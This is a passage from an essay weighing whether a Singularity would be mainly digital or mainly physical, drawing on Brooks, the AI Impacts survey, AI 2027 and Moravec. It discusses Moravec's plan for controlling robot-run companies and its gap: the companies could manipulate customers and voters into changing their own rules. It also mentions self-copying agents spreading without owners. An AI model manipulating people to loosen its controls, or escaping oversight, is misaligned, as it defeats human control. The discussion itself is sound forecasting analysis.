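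Brooks has good evidence that human help matters for Waymo's cars. His *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026) describes a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when the cars met more than 7,000 dark traffic lights. Some cars sent requests for a person to confirm what to do. The requests piled up, and stationary taxis blocked junctions.

Brooks predicts that "deployable dexterity will remain pathetic compared to human hands" for the ten years to 2036. This is too vague to grade, especially since he adds that dexterity could improve markedly and still be pathetic. His 2018 forecast that dexterous robot hands would become generally available between 2030 and 2040 is easier to check.

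Brooks's software forecasts have held up more loosely. In 2018 he predicted that sometime between 2023 and 2027 researchers would agree on what AI's next big thing was. Language models met that description in 2023, though he admits he had no idea what it would be.

In August 2026 Brooks explained in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* why he expects delays. He argues that a research idea takes ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, software typically takes another twenty to spread widely, hardware takes longer, and reshaping the economy takes more than fifty. Excitement about a technology can appear within months, which leads people to expect the slower stages to move just as fast.

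ChatGPT is a counterexample to the second figure. OpenAI reported in October 2025, less than three years after releasing ChatGPT, that it had 800 million weekly users. Brooks could answer that using a chatbot is different from rebuilding a business around it. But when a reader suggested that the cycles might be getting shorter, he replied only that people always think their own time is different, which is a reason for caution but not evidence about how fast AI is spreading.

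### Forecasts that separate thinking from building

In late 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers about dozens of milestones. Their combined forecast gave AI an even chance of wiring a new home within about 17 years and of proving theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals within about 22. They expected the physical skill first, but probably had the order wrong, because AI has improved quickly at research mathematics since then.

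Answers in the same survey depended heavily on the wording of the question. The researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but of being able to fully automate every occupation only by 2116. A job is a collection of tasks, so the two dates should be much closer. Physical work may explain part of the gap, but we can't tell how much from the survey.

Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project predicted that superintelligent software would arrive about a year before mass-produced robots. Their scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, has AI matching the best programmers in March 2027, becoming superintelligent by the end of that year and directing the mass production of robots in 2028. The project has since revised its dates more than once, but the order matters more here than the dates.

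Denain and Rivière's forecast of robot production implies a longer gap, partly because they assume that ordinary engineers run the factories, whereas Kokotajlo's team assumes that a superintelligence organises people far better than they organise themselves. Some manufacturers are even more optimistic. Brooks cites the chief executive of a humanoid company who expects the robots to be in 10% of American households by 2030. That would take about 13 million robots, more than Denain and Rivière's most optimistic figure for a year's worldwide production.

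### What each thesis implies

The writers on each side rarely answer the same questions, so some of the entries below are inferences from their arguments:

| | Digital-domain thesis | Physical-machine thesis |
|---|---|---|
| Form of powerful AI | Programs and their copies (Hutter, Hanson) | Robots that build robots and factories (Davidson and Hadshar) |
| What it competes for | Computing power (Hutter) | Customers, then room to grow in space (Moravec) |
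| What limits its growth | Hardware and energy (Hanson), or an upper limit to intelligence (Hutter) | Experiments (Kelly), scarce parts (Denain and Rivière), slow adoption (Brooks) |
| Where people could control it | Rules on how AI reproduces (Müller and colleagues); access to data centres (inferred) | Ownership, taxes and built-in laws (Moravec); permits for factories and power stations (inferred) |
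| What people would notice first | New computer factories, then events too fast to follow (Hutter) | AI telling human workers what to do (Davidson and Hadshar) |

Moravec appears on the physical side because his 1993 essay deals mostly with the century before cyberspace takes over. The essay also contains the most detailed plan for control. He expects robots to run whole companies by about 2050, while people live on taxes that the companies pay. Only humans would vote. Each company's software would contain a version of corporate law to remove any motive to cheat, and "police" clauses would make law-abiding companies act together against any that broke the law. People who wanted to turn themselves into powerful machines would have to give up their legal rights and leave Earth.

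Moravec partly describes a weakness in his own plan. He expects the companies to build detailed models of human psychology and steer their customers "like adults redirecting toddlers", but those customers are also the voters who are supposed to set the companies' taxes and laws. A company could obey every rule in its software while persuading people to change the rules, unless the built-in laws also covered political persuasion.

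Either kind of Singularity would involve a lot of construction early on, so the first signs would not distinguish the two theses well. Later, if the digital side is right, power would go to whoever had the best programs, even when others owned more equipment.

### Observations that would favour one side

Better robots alone would not settle the dispute, because a capable household robot could result from either better hands or better software that made simple grippers good enough. It would be more informative if one kind of progress continued while the other stalled. The thresholds below are inferred from the arguments and are not the writers' own forecasts.

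| Observation | Deadline | Side it would favour |
|---|---|---|
| AI software doubles in efficiency four times on a fixed stock of chips, each time faster than before | End of 2030 | Digital: progress accelerates without more hardware |
| Self-copying agents survive for 90 days without any owner's help and evolve changes that help them spread | End of 2030 | Digital: programs compete without people copying them |
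| A company with less than a third of its largest rival's computing power leads Epoch AI's index for 12 months | End of 2030 | Digital: better programs outweigh more chips |
| World output grows by over 10% in a year with fewer than 10 million general-purpose robots in use | End of 2035 | Digital: the economy changes without many robots |
| Growth in the supply of AI chips falls below 20% a year, and annual gains on Epoch AI's index fall by at least half | End of 2030 | Physical: hardware sets the pace |
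| Robots do 90% of the work in robot factories, and the number of robots doubles within a year | End of 2035 | Physical: machines that build machines drive growth |
| AI outperforms leading biologists at designing drugs, but the typical new drug still needs over six years of human trials, compared with about eight now | End of 2035 | Physical: experiments set the pace |
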